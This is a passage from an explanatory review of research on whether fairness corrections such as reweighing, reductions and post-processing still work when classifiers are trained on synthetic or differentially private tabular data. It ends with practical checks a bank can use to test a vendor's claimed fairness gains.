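| DECAF | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| GReaT | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
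| PATE-GAN | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

On the law data, all six tables scored between 0.91 and 0.93 after reweighing. The average gap, which is 1 minus the score, fell from 0.25 to about 0.09 for the CTGAN table and from 0.13 to about 0.08 for the real table. Reweighing removed the extra unfairness that CTGAN had introduced, so the students were treated about as fairly as they would have been if the real data had been corrected.

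This also casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' suggested explanation for their result, which is that a generator may itself act as a fairness correction, so that applying another correction adds to its effect. Before any correction, the synthetic table scored lower than the real one in 8 of the 15 combinations of generator and dataset, higher in 5 and the same in 2. CTGAN, which had the largest gains, never started with a higher score than the real data.

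Some of the high fairness scores come from classifiers that predict poorly. On the Open University data, PATE-GAN's table has a fairness score of 0.97 after reweighing, but its classifiers rank students no better than chance. Before correction, DECAF's table had an AUC of 0.51 there and 0.47 on the school data, where real data gave 0.97. Guessing also produces small gaps between groups, so DECAF's fairness scores of 0.91 on these datasets are not evidence that it removed bias successfully. Liu and colleagues still rate DECAF as having the best balance between fairness and privacy, though they acknowledge its poor predictive performance.

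ADS-GAN and CTGAN give the best evidence that pre-processing can transfer. After reweighing, classifiers trained on their tables had AUCs within 0.02 of those trained on the real table for both larger datasets, and their fairness scores were similar or slightly higher. Suppression worked nearly as well. On the law data with CTGAN, it improved fairness by 17.7%, compared with 21.5% for reweighing, and raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.84, the same as with real data. Much of the unfairness in CTGAN's table therefore seems to have come from classifiers using race directly. Suppression deletes a column, which works the same way on any table, so this is an easier case than correcting for proxies.

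The results were less encouraging on the school data, where reweighing raised the real table's score by 4% but lowered the scores of four of the five synthetic tables. However, the test set contains only about 119 students. If half are girls, one more mistake about a girl changes the error-rate gap by nearly 0.02. Liu and colleagues note that synthetic data are less stable when the original dataset is small.

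They also ran each generator only once per dataset because computing power was limited. A second CTGAN table might have started at 0.80 or 0.85 instead of 0.75, and the gain from reweighing would probably have changed with it. The data split may also be a problem, because they describe generating the synthetic tables before splitting the real and synthetic tables into training and test parts. If they fitted the generators to the whole real table, they included the students in the test set, which could make the synthetic training data look better than they are.

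The DECAF results are particularly hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't state in the main text which causal graph DECAF used or which links it removed. They used the recommended default settings in synthcity, a Python library of generators. Its documentation describes a version of DECAF that by default learns a causal graph from the data and trains for 100 iterations. It lists no setting for choosing which links to remove, although the function that generates rows accepts extra arguments. The researchers may therefore have run DECAF without removing any links. In that case, DECAF's high fairness scores would come from a generator that had learned little, and the experiment would not test DECAF's method.

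### Tuned generators and other kinds of correction

Guimarães (2025), in *Fairness Assessment and Mitigation in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, a master's dissertation at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, paid more attention to the quality of the synthetic data. It compares six generators:

- CTGAN and CTABGAN+, another GAN
- TVAE, a neural network that compresses rows and learns to reconstruct them
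- TabDDPM, a diffusion model
- RealTabFormer, a language model
- ARF, which uses random forests

The datasets are Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Bank Marketing contains 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank. Its label is whether the customer opened a term deposit, and the protected group is people under 25 or aged 60 and over.

Guimarães divided each dataset into five parts and rotated their roles, using three to train the generator, one to choose its settings, and one to test the classifiers. For most generators, Guimarães tried 20 settings in each rotation and kept those whose synthetic data gave the best predictions on real records. The whole search took more than 40 days of GPU time. The final classifiers were boosted trees, trained on tables the same size as the real training data.

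The reductions method is an in-processing correction that repeatedly reweights the records and retrains the classifier, with heavier penalties for whichever fairness constraint the last version violated. The threshold optimizer is a post-processing correction that sets different cutoffs for different groups. Although neither is pre-processing, Guimarães fitted both to the synthetic records when the classifier was trained on synthetic data, so the experiment does test whether a correction learned from synthetic records works on real ones.

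Before correction, synthetic data gave a larger demographic parity gap than real data in 18 of 24 combinations of generator and dataset, though many of the differences were small. The table shows the gap on real people before and after applying the reductions method with demographic parity as the target.

| Training data | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.180 → 0.016 | 0.214 → 0.014 | 0.164 → 0.018 | 0.068 → 0.042 |
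| RealTabFormer | 0.202 → 0.034 | 0.272 → 0.010 | 0.172 → 0.034 | 0.080 → 0.066 |
| TabDDPM | 0.176 → 0.021 | 0.196 → 0.014 | 0.166 → 0.026 | 0.130 → 0.212 |
| ARF | 0.176 → 0.029 | 0.122 → 0.022 | 0.186 → 0.032 | 0.140 → 0.121 |
| CTGAN | 0.192 → 0.039 | 0.242 → 0.020 | 0.126 → 0.020 | 0.068 → 0.056 |
| TVAE | 0.230 → 0.095 | 0.218 → 0.018 | 0.166 → 0.072 | 0.092 → 0.046 |
| CTABGAN+ | 0.234 → 0.130 | 0.262 → 0.050 | 0.172 → 0.054 | 0.148 → 0.074 |

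Guimarães concludes that corrections work about as well on synthetic data as on real data, provided the synthetic data are good. This mostly holds on the three larger datasets, where the gap remaining after correction was at most 0.023 larger than with real data in 13 of the 18 synthetic cases. The gap was smaller than with real data only for RealTabFormer on Bank Marketing, and TabDDPM tied with the real data on that dataset.

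The corrections also reduced predictive performance by about the same amount on real and synthetic data. Guimarães measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On Adult, the reductions method lowered it from 0.640 to 0.574 with real data and from 0.628 to 0.572 with RealTabFormer's data. But the drop was largest with CTABGAN+, from 0.510 to 0.391, and that generator also had the worst remaining gap.

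TVAE and CTABGAN+ account for all five of the larger shortfalls. This may be because their synthetic tables had the smallest differences between groups in the share of positive labels. Guimarães reports these shares for the first of the five rotations. In the real COMPAS data, 48.2% of the protected group and 38.7% of the others reoffended, a difference of 9.5 points. The difference was only 2.2 points in TVAE's table and −1.7 in CTABGAN+'s, where the protected group had the lower rate. The other four generators kept differences of 6.5 to 11.3 points, and their corrected classifiers had smaller remaining gaps. On Adult, TVAE and CTABGAN+ again had the smallest differences, in this case between men and women, and again left the largest gaps after correction.

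This is what should happen if a correction can remove only the bias that the synthetic table contains. The evidence comes from only six generators, though, and the same two were also among the weaker ones in other respects. The pattern is also unclear on Bank Marketing. Still, anyone with access to the real data can easily check how much the groups' labels differ in each table. If they differ much less in the synthetic table, a correction fitted to it will probably leave too much of the gap.

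On German Credit, some corrections failed even with real data, so the generator isn't always the cause of a failed correction. The threshold optimizer increased the demographic parity gap from 0.068 to 0.088. The reductions method did not change the classifier's results when the aim was equalized odds, probably because boosted trees can fit 600 training records almost perfectly, leaving no difference in training error rates to correct. Guimarães suggests that the cause is the dataset's small size or differences between the training and test records. The gaps are also hard to measure because each test set has only 200 people, about 62 of them women.

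### Why the verdicts differ

The size of an improvement depends on the size of the gap before correction, and generators change that gap unpredictably. In Guimarães's results on Adult, the reductions method aimed at equalized odds cut the gap from 0.086 to 0.030 with real data and from 0.224 to 0.057 with CTGAN's synthetic data. This result could support Liu and colleagues, because the improvement was three times as large on synthetic data, or Bhanot and colleagues, because the remaining gap was almost twice as large.

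The studies also use different criteria for success. Bhanot and colleagues want synthetic data to behave like real data, so a correction that affects the two differently is a problem even if the classifier ends up fairer. Liu and colleagues want fair predictions, so they welcome anything that raises the fairness score. If a synthetic table starts out fairer than the real one and gains little from reweighing, it fails Bhanot and colleagues' criterion but may still satisfy Liu and colleagues'.

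Liu and colleagues discuss the disagreement, though they compare their results with Bhanot's 2023 doctoral dissertation instead of the 2022 study. The dissertation also applied reweighing to HealthGAN's data and found only a marginal improvement. Liu and colleagues suggest that reweighing may not suit HealthGAN. That is possible, but their own results vary so much between generators and datasets that a small effect could occur without any incompatibility.

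The choice of fairness measure could also change the conclusion. On real Adult data, the reductions method nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.086 to 0.292. On synthetic data from RealTabFormer, it raised the equalized odds gap from 0.094 to 0.233. Anyone who measured only equalized odds would conclude that the correction did harm, though less on synthetic data. Reweighing also aims at demographic parity, but neither Bhanot and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured demographic parity. Bhanot and colleagues left it out on purpose, because disease rates can really differ between groups of patients.

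The quality of the generators probably also matters. Guimarães chose settings that made the synthetic data useful for prediction, while Liu and colleagues used defaults. Bhanot and colleagues chose how long to train HealthGAN by how closely its records resembled real ones without copying them. Guimarães didn't correct data from untuned generators, so the dissertation can't show how much tuning helped the corrections. But the remaining gaps were generally smaller for generators whose data gave better predictions.

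The three studies suggest that, with a good generator and several thousand real records, correcting synthetic data can leave a gap about as small as correcting the real data would. The most reliable experiment supports this for in-processing and post-processing. The evidence for pre-processing, which corrects the table before training, is weaker and comes mainly from two generators on two student datasets, with one run each.

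| | Bhanot and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Guimarães |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Two health datasets | Three student datasets | Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS, German Credit |
| Generators | HealthGAN | Five, with default settings | Six, tuned for prediction |
| Corrections | Reweighing with a tuned cutoff, one in-processing method, two cutoff methods | Four pre-processing methods | One in-processing method, one post-processing method |
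| Classifiers | Random forest | Four kinds | Boosted trees |
| Repetition | Ten splits, with a new generator for each | One run per generator | Five rotations, with a new generator for each |
| Fairness measures | Equal opportunity, average odds, equalized odds | Average of ABROCA, error-rate gap and equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity, equalized odds |
| Main comparison | Significance of the change from the baseline | Percentage change in the fairness score | Remaining gap and predictive performance |
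| Verdict on synthetic data | Corrections may be less effective | Corrections are more effective | Corrections are about as effective if the data are good |
| Support for the verdict | Mixed: true of MIMIC-III, but not of reweighing on the cardiovascular data | Weak: larger gains often came from worse starting points | Fairly strong on the three larger datasets, but no pre-processing |

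## Corrections applied to differentially private synthetic tables

Only one generator in those three studies offered differential privacy: PATE-GAN, which Liu and colleagues ran at ε = 1. The noise that privacy requires could distort the counts and links that a correction relies on. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested this on a larger scale, with eight corrections, twelve privacy budgets and their four pipelines.

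### The benchmark

| Dataset | Records | Label | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47,621 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 5,050 | Reoffending | Race |
| ACSIncome (Utah, 2018) | 16,337 | Income above $38,000, the median | Sex |
| BiasOnDemand | 30,000 | An artificial yes/no outcome | An artificial group |

ACSIncome is a newer set of US census records. BiasOnDemand is a program that produces artificial data with a chosen kind and amount of bias. Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted its settings until the gaps were large enough to give the corrections plenty to remove.

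The researchers mainly used AIM to generate the synthetic data, and repeated part of the work with MST. Both generators require columns with few distinct values, so on Adult the researchers grouped ages into five-year bands, working hours into 20-hour bands and countries into continents. They used twelve privacy budgets from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20, five of them below 1. They trained boosted trees (XGBoost), random forests and logistic regressions, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. They tested every classifier on held-out records from the original dataset.

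The eight corrections come from AIF360:

- **Pre-processing:** reweighing, the disparate impact remover and learned fair representations.
- **In-processing:** exponentiated gradient, which is the reductions method that Guimarães also used, and grid search, which trains classifiers with a range of fairness penalties and keeps the best one.
- **Post-processing:** reject option classification, equalized odds post-processing and a calibrated version of the latter. Reject option classification changes only close decisions. If an applicant's score is near the cutoff, it approves a woman and refuses a man. Equalized odds post-processing changes some decisions at random, with probabilities that equalise the groups' true and false positive rates. The calibrated version also tries to keep the predicted probabilities accurate.

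### What each correction did

Angelozzi and Arcolezi plot the results for each correction instead of tabulating them, so their findings by method are mostly qualitative.

Reweighing AIM's tables narrowed the demographic parity gap on all four datasets. It also lowered accuracy and F1, but less than the other pre-processing methods did. The equal opportunity gap narrowed only a little, as expected, since reweighing targets demographic parity. A looser privacy budget made the classifiers more accurate but hardly changed how much reweighing helped. A plausible reason is that reweighing needs only four counts, which privacy noise barely alters unless a group is very small.

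The disparate impact remover did almost nothing, and in some cases made both fairness and accuracy slightly worse. A likely reason is that categories were coded as integers. If 1 means clerical, 2 means farming and 3 means technical, then farming becomes the midpoint between clerical and technical jobs, even though the categories have no such order.

Learned fair representations brought the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps close to zero at every privacy budget but caused the largest losses in accuracy. In some runs, mainly on COMPAS, the new representation lost one of the two labels, so no classifier could learn from it. Results varied so much between seeds that Angelozzi and Arcolezi left this method's confidence intervals out of their plots.

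Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected synthetic pipeline but narrowed the gaps only moderately, leaving them larger than the same method did on real data. Grid search rarely had any effect. The researchers tried 25 combinations of settings for each method, and the results barely changed. But they didn't vary the fairness constraint or the amount of unfairness it allowed, which directly control how much of the gap remains. Guimarães found that the reductions method could remove most of the demographic parity gap on non-private synthetic data, so the settings, rather than privacy noise, may partly explain the weak results here.

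Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing gave the best combinations of fairness and accuracy. Calibrated equalized odds was less reliable and sometimes improved one measure while leaving another unchanged. In six versions of the BiasOnDemand data, reject option classification often brought the gaps close to zero but lowered accuracy or F1 by between a few percentage points and a little over ten. Equalized odds post-processing usually reduced them more for a similar improvement in fairness.

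The ranking was similar for all three classifiers. The main exception was logistic regression on Adult, where several corrections seemed to do more damage. The uncorrected model was accurate but missed many high earners. The corrections lowered its accuracy but helped it find more of them. Most of the apparent damage disappeared when the researchers measured F1 instead of accuracy.

The generator made more difference. With MST, accuracy stayed well below that of the same corrections on real data, even at ε = 20. Reweighing still narrowed the demographic parity gap with little further loss of accuracy, but on Adult it widened the equal opportunity gap.

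### What the pooled tests measure

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also compared each corrected classifier with an uncorrected one of the same type, using the same dataset, privacy budget and seed. The table gives the average change in the size of each gap when AIM generated the synthetic data.

| Gap | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Share of pairs in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
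| Equal opportunity | −0.119 | −0.121 to −0.116 | 72.6% |
| Demographic parity | −0.088 | −0.090 to −0.086 | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +0.020 | +0.019 to +0.021 | 40.0% |

These averages combine pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, so they don't show how well pre-processing works on its own. A large improvement from reject option classification can raise the average even if the disparate impact remover does nothing. The demographic parity gap did not narrow in about a quarter of the pairs, even with the strongest methods included.

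The intervals are also too narrow, because the 20,998 pairs come from only four datasets and many of them share a synthetic table. The intervals are therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a fifth dataset. The averages also don't measure transfer, because they compare corrected synthetic data with uncorrected synthetic data, not with corrected real data.

The increase in the accuracy gap is less surprising than it looks. If a share b of a group are positive cases, the classifier's accuracy for that group is

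b × (true positive rate) + (1 − b) × (1 − false positive rate)

If a correction gives men and women on Adult the same true positive rate (50%) and the same false positive rate (10%), accuracy still differs by 8 points. It is 86% for women and 78% for men, because 10.9% of women have a high income, compared with 30.3% of men.

A second test compared the three stages. It gave each classifier a score that combines its accuracy or F1 (U) with its equal opportunity or demographic parity gap (m):

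S = √(0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²)

A perfect classifier with no gap scores zero, so lower scores are better. For each stage, the researchers took the method with the best score in each run, excluding the calibrated post-processing method. Post-processing scored 0.020 lower than pre-processing on average and did better in 72.8% of the comparisons. It scored 0.029 lower than in-processing on average and did better in 79.2%. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, an improvement of 0.020 is equivalent to closing a gap of 0.11. That is a useful advantage, but pre-processing did at least as well in more than a quarter of the comparisons. The score also gives accuracy and fairness equal weight and ignores the accuracy gap.

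### Why adjusting the predictions worked best

Angelozzi and Arcolezi's explanation is that post-processing acts on the classifier's output, whereas reweighing and exponentiated gradient have to learn a correction from synthetic records that privacy noise has distorted. Post-processing can change the decisions directly, as long as the classifier's scores still separate good applicants from bad ones.

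Among the bank's 200 test applicants, the classifier approved 80% of the men whom the officers had approved and 30% of those they had refused. For women, the rates were 70% and 20%. Equalized odds post-processing would turn one in eleven of the men's approvals into refusals, and one in eleven of the women's refusals into approvals. Both sexes would then have a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 27%. The demographic parity gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.09, and accuracy from 76% to 73%.

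Post-processing also had an advantage in the main experiment because the researchers tuned it on real records that the pre-processing methods did not use. The generator's privacy guarantee does not cover the people in those records, so tuning on them weakened the privacy protection.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on the three real datasets without real tuning records. They fitted the generator to 80% of the real records, used three-quarters of its output for training and tuned the post-processing methods on the rest. Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing still gave the best results, so access to real tuning records was not the main reason for their success. The synthetic tuning records did have a more noticeable effect below ε = 1.

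This check used AIM, which reproduces links between pairs of columns well. A worse generator could distort the results of post-processing in the same way it distorts those of the correlation remover. In Bhanot and colleagues' experiments, the cutoff method of Hardt and colleagues reversed the direction of the gap on synthetic cardiovascular data.

Post-processing has other drawbacks for a bank. It requires each applicant's sex at the time of the decision, and everyone who trains a classifier on a published table has to apply it again. Equalized odds post-processing also makes some decisions at random, so two people with identical files can get different answers. Reweighing doesn't add this randomness, and it doesn't require the applicant's sex at the time of the decision if the classifier is trained without the sex column. It could be the better choice even though it did less well in the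 benchmark.

### A rerun with MST

Golob and colleagues ran the same benchmark software on MST's tables to compare the software's eight corrections with their own edge cuts inside the generator. They used XGBoost and five seeds. The table shows the absolute demographic parity gap on real held-out people.

| Correction | Adult, ε = 1 | Adult, ε = 10 | COMPAS, ε = 1 | COMPAS, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
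| None | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| **Pre-processing:** reweighing | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.205 |
| Learned fair representations | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| **In-processing:** exponentiated gradient | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.053 |
| Grid search | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| **Post-processing:** reject option | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
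| Equalized odds | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.485 | 0.415 |
| **Inside the generator:** unawareness | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| Demographic parity | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.148 |

Many of these results agree with Angelozzi and Arcolezi's. Grid search changed nothing, the disparate impact remover didn't help, and equalized odds post-processing left small gaps everywhere. The calibrated version was even less reliable than they had found, more than doubling the gap on COMPAS at both privacy budgets.

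Reweighing is the exception, because it widened the gap on Adult at both budgets and on COMPAS at ε = 1. Only on COMPAS at ε = 10 did it help, halving the gap. Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that reweighing narrowed the demographic parity gap with MST too, so the different generator can't fully explain the conflicting results. The classifier can't explain them either, because both teams used XGBoost with MST. An error in the original code also seems less likely, since the journal's page for that paper marks its software and data as "Reproduced".

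Chance is a better explanation, given that Golob and colleagues used five seeds instead of 20 and reported no measure of spread. The "unawareness" row of their table gives a rough idea of the noise. In their main experiments on Adult, none of the 15 private marginals-based graphs they checked had a direct link between the protected attribute and income, so cutting that link for fairness through unawareness had no effect. If the same was true in the rerun, the differences of 0.005 and 0.011 between the "unawareness" and "none" rows on Adult are due to chance. The increases with reweighing, 0.019 and 0.012, are not much larger.

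Reweighing may also have overcorrected. Classifiers trained on MST's version of Adult already predict few high incomes, so the uncorrected gap is small. Extra weight on high-income women could then reverse the gap, and a change from 0.068 in favour of men to 0.087 in favour of women would appear as an increase in a table that reports only the gap's size. Golob and colleagues don't report the direction, so this is a guess.

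On Adult, the cuts inside the generator for demographic parity left a gap of 0.006 at ε = 10, compared with 0.015 for equalized odds post-processing. On COMPAS, the cuts left a gap of 0.148, compared with 0.023 for post-processing. Golob and colleagues suggest that cuts achieve less when the private generator's graph has few links to remove.

Accuracy doesn't show how much these corrections reduce predictive power. Golob and colleagues report that every method's accuracy was within a point of what the classifier would get by always predicting the more common label, which is 76% on Adult and 53% on COMPAS. Learned fair representations did even worse. The rerun doesn't include AUC, so a small gap could mean either that a method removed bias or that the classifier made nearly the same prediction for everyone.

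### SAFES: private synthesis followed by pre-processing

*SAFES* (Giddens, Lang and Liu, 2024) provides the numbers on pre-processing that the benchmark lacks. In the SAFES procedure, a differentially private generator produces a table, and a pre-processing method then corrects it without using the real records again. Giddens and colleagues tested AIM followed by an optimised transformation, and DP-CTGAN (a private version of CTGAN) followed by reweighing.

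The optimised transformation, which Calmon and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes features and labels at random but leaves the protected attribute alone. It chooses the probabilities of the changes by solving an optimisation problem with three parts:

1. The groups must have similar label rates. For any label y and groups a and b, |P(y | a) / P(y | b) − 1| ≤ η, where a smaller η means a stricter correction.
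2. Individual records must stay realistic. On Adult, the probability of lowering someone's income category is at most 0.1 and the probability of changing their age by a decade is at most 0.05. Larger changes in age, or changes of more than one stage in education, are forbidden.
3. Among all transformations that meet these conditions, the method picks the one that changes the overall distribution of the data least.

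Giddens and colleagues used only four features of Adult (race, sex, age and education) and five of COMPAS. They trained logistic regressions on 75% of the records, or on a synthetic table of the same size, and tested them on the other 25%. They attempted 35 runs for each setting. The table gives the average demographic parity gap between the sexes on Adult and between Black and white defendants on COMPAS, with the AUC in brackets. The corrected rows use the stricter of the two η values tried for each dataset.

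| | Real data | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, uncorrected | 0.180 (0.824) | 0.178 (0.791) | 0.183 (0.823) | 0.182 (0.824) |
| Adult, corrected | 0.063 (0.789) | 0.040 (0.758) | 0.061 (0.788) | 0.063 (0.790) |
| COMPAS, uncorrected | 0.280 (0.720) | 0.218 (0.601) | 0.270 (0.716) | 0.284 (0.720) |
| COMPAS, corrected | 0.191 (0.713) | 0.122 (0.589) | 0.180 (0.711) | 0.195 (0.713) |

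At ε = 1, the correction narrowed the gap on Adult by 0.122 with synthetic data and 0.117 with real data. On COMPAS, the reductions were 0.090 and 0.089. The loss of AUC was also almost the same with real and synthetic data. This is the clearest evidence so far that pre-processing can transfer, even under a fairly strict privacy guarantee. With uncorrected synthetic Adult data at ε = 1, the classifier missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men, an equal opportunity gap of 37.5 percentage points. The correction reduced it to 0.3 points.

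The test was easy, though, because with so few columns AIM can measure every pair that matters and there are few proxies for it to miss. The correction also left a third of the gap on Adult and two-thirds on COMPAS, with both real and synthetic data. On Adult, it reduced the difference in labels between the sexes from 0.193 to 0.022 in the real training data, but almost equalising the labels again did not guarantee equal predictions.

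Problems appeared at the smallest privacy budgets. At ε = 0.01, the uncorrected gap on Adult was only 0.046, but the classifier found just 10% of high earners. On COMPAS, noise sometimes made the optimisation problem impossible to solve. With the stricter η, about 30% of attempts failed at ε = 0.01 and 0.03.

Even with a loose privacy budget, AIM didn't accurately reproduce links among three columns, because Giddens and colleagues had it measure only pairs of columns. In the real COMPAS data, the share of people who did not reoffend was 13.6 percentage points higher among white women than among everyone else. In AIM's version at ε = 10, the difference was 19.1 points. A correction for race and sex combined would therefore start from the wrong label rates.

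The repeated runs also help to judge the rerun by Golob and colleagues. With AIM's version of COMPAS at ε = 1, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.059 between runs, so an average over five runs would typically be off by about 0.026. If MST varies as much, the increase of 0.023 that Golob and colleagues found with reweighing at this budget could easily be chance. At ε = 10 the standard deviation was only 0.003, so the halving of the gap they found there is more likely to be real.

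### Reweighing with a private GAN

Giddens and colleagues tested reweighing itself in their second combination. On the real Adult data, with age left as a number, reweighing reduced the gap between the sexes from 0.196 to 0.167. On DP-CTGAN's tables, the average gap fell from 0.160 to 0.133 at ε = 10 and from 0.164 to 0.143 at ε = 100. The reductions of 0.027 and 0.021 are close to the 0.029 on real data, but the gaps had standard deviations of around 0.1 between runs, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

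At ε = 3.2, the average gap fell from 0.113 to 0.007, but the standard deviation after reweighing was 0.126. Many of the individual classifiers must have had large gaps, some favouring men and others favouring women, which cancelled out in the average. A bank that publishes one table gets only one of those classifiers, which may have a large gap.

The results on German Credit have a similar problem. Reweighing the real data reduced the gap in favour of men from 0.187 to 0.127 and lowered accuracy only from 76.4% to 76.0%. With reweighed DP-CTGAN data at ε = 5, the average gap was 0.020 in favour of women, but accuracy was 57.2%, below the roughly 70% that approving everyone would achieve. Giddens and colleagues conclude that synthetic data improved fairness beyond what reweighing achieved, though they acknowledge that gains from privacy noise come with low predictive performance. They did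 not report results for synthetic data without reweighing, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the correction.

They suggest that grouping numeric columns into categories and using a method such as AIM may work better than using a private GAN. But generating and correcting a table with all 48,842 Adult records took 7 seconds with three columns, 12 with four and 35 with five, and they expect the time to grow exponentially as columns are added. Replacing the transformation with reweighing would only partly solve this, because AIM also slows down as columns are added. A bank with many columns in its table would probably have to drop some or merge categories first.

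## Checking whether a fairness gain is real

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a corrected synthetic loan table and claims that the correction reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.20 to 0.04. Both numbers could be accurate even if the correction makes little difference to the women who apply for loans. The bank should run several checks before accepting the claim, because each detects a different failure.

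### Test on real people with a recorded group

The vendor may have measured the 0.04 gap on synthetic applicants. The gap among real people can be much larger, as it was with MST's version of COMPAS, so the bank should test on real applicants whose records neither the generator nor the classifier has used.

It also needs enough of them. If r is a group's approval rate and n its number of test applicants, the standard error of the gap is

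√(r_m(1 − r_m)/n_m + r_w(1 − r_w)/n_w)

With approval rates near 50% and 100 applicants of each sex, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.14, so the test can't distinguish a gap of 0.04 from one of 0.15. With 2,500 of each, the margin is ±0.03. Adding more men doesn't make up for a shortage of women. With 10,000 men and 100 women, the margin is still ±0.10.

Guessing each applicant's group makes the gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the bank infers sex from first names, has equal numbers of men and women, and is wrong about 15% of each. If men's real approval rate is 60% and women's is 40%, the applicants it labels men have a rate of 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 57%, and those it labels women have a rate of 43%, so a real gap of 20 percentage points appears as 14.

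### Choose the measure before the correction

A vendor that computes many fairness measures can report whichever one improved. If a useless correction were equally likely to improve or worsen each of four unrelated measures, at least one would improve 94% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the chance is lower, but a vendor has many to choose from. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort and colleagues (2022) counted 109 measures in 324 publications with experiments, and 45% of the publications used only one.

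The choice of fairness measure can reverse a ranking of corrections. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 corrections, counting variants, on eight prediction tasks with real data. Learned fair representations had the best average rank for the demographic parity gap and the worst for the error-rate gap. Reject option classification, when aimed at demographic parity, worsened both accuracy and fairness in 1.3% of cases when fairness was measured by the demographic parity gap, and in 22.6% when it was measured by average odds.

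Before seeing any results, the bank should write down the fairness measure, the approval cutoff, the largest gap it will accept and the lowest AUC it will accept. The choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity depends mainly on how much the bank trusts the labels.

### Report the final gap and each group's rates

A large improvement may only reflect a bad starting point, as with several of the percentage gains that Liu and colleagues reported. When the starting gap is small, a correction can widen it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an agricultural model whose demographic parity gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031 after a correction that sets a separate cutoff for each group. The correction was counterproductive in three of the four cases with a starting gap below 0.05. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a good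 reason to measure the gap before correcting it.

The gap can shrink because more women are approved, fewer men are approved, or both. If the bank approved 60% of men and 40% of women before the correction, it could reach a gap of 0.04 by approving 60% of men and 56% of women, 52% and 48%, or 44% and 40%. The last option only reduces approvals for men. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports that existing corrections for tabular data often help the disadvantaged group but leave the other group significantly worse off. That loss is unavoidable if the bank can make only a fixed number of loans, but the bank should know about it. The vendor should report both groups' approval rates and give the gap a sign, so the bank can see whether the correction has reversed which group is favored.

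### Compare with corrected real data and with post-processing

The bank should apply the same correction to its real table and test both classifiers on the same applicants, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi do in their four pipelines. The comparison shows whether the correction transfers. If neither classifier has a small gap, the correction is at fault and a better generator won't help.

It is also useful to compare the corrected classifier with an uncorrected one that has a separate cutoff for each group, which is a form of post-processing. Researchers often skip this comparison. Of the 114 publications with pre-processing methods that Hort and colleagues reviewed, 50 did not compare their method with any other correction, and only 16 compared it with post-processing.

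*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared 11,000 models trained on six real datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. Some models were uncorrected, and others used pre-processing or in-processing corrections. For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt took the most accurate model and set a separate cutoff for each group. This simple method was at least as accurate as the other models at every level of the equalized odds gap. The two pre-processing methods tested, learned fair representations and the correlation remover, gave poor combinations of fairness and accuracy.

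Cruz and Hardt also identify two mistakes that had made post-processing look worse in earlier studies. The first is using different underlying classifiers. If the vendor trains boosted trees on its corrected table and compares them with a post-processed logistic regression, the trees may do better only because they are a more accurate type of classifier. The second is comparing methods that leave different gaps. Post-processing usually closes the gap completely, while pre-processing leaves some of it and so loses less accuracy. If the vendor's table leaves a gap of 0.04, the post-processed classifier should be allowed to leave the same gap.

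To compare corrections that use different classifiers, Cruz and Hardt remove the fairness constraint from each corrected model by choosing the cutoffs that make it most accurate, regardless of the gap between groups. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how good the model's underlying scores are, and so whether a correction looked better only because its model was a better predictor.

If a bank is allowed to set separate cutoffs for men and women, and doing so gives a smaller gap than the vendor's corrected table at the same accuracy, the bank has little reason to buy the table for this purpose. The vendor's claim could still be true, and a US lender may not be allowed to use separate cutoffs.

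### Repeat with several tables and seeds

Results from a single synthetic table may be due to luck. The invented gaps below are for three tables that the same generator produced with different random seeds.

| Synthetic table | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

A vendor that compares table 1 before correction with table 2 after correction can report an improvement of 0.20. Matched pairs, which compare each table with its own corrected version, give an average improvement of 0.06. They also show that the effect is consistent, which is hard to see from the two middle columns because the tables differ so much. Both members of a pair should use the same classifier seed, data split and test applicants.

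Hort and colleagues found that only 143 of the 324 publications reported the number of runs, most often ten or five. A bank needs several synthetic tables to find out whether the method works. To judge one particular table, it should train several classifiers on that table and look at the worst result as well as the average.

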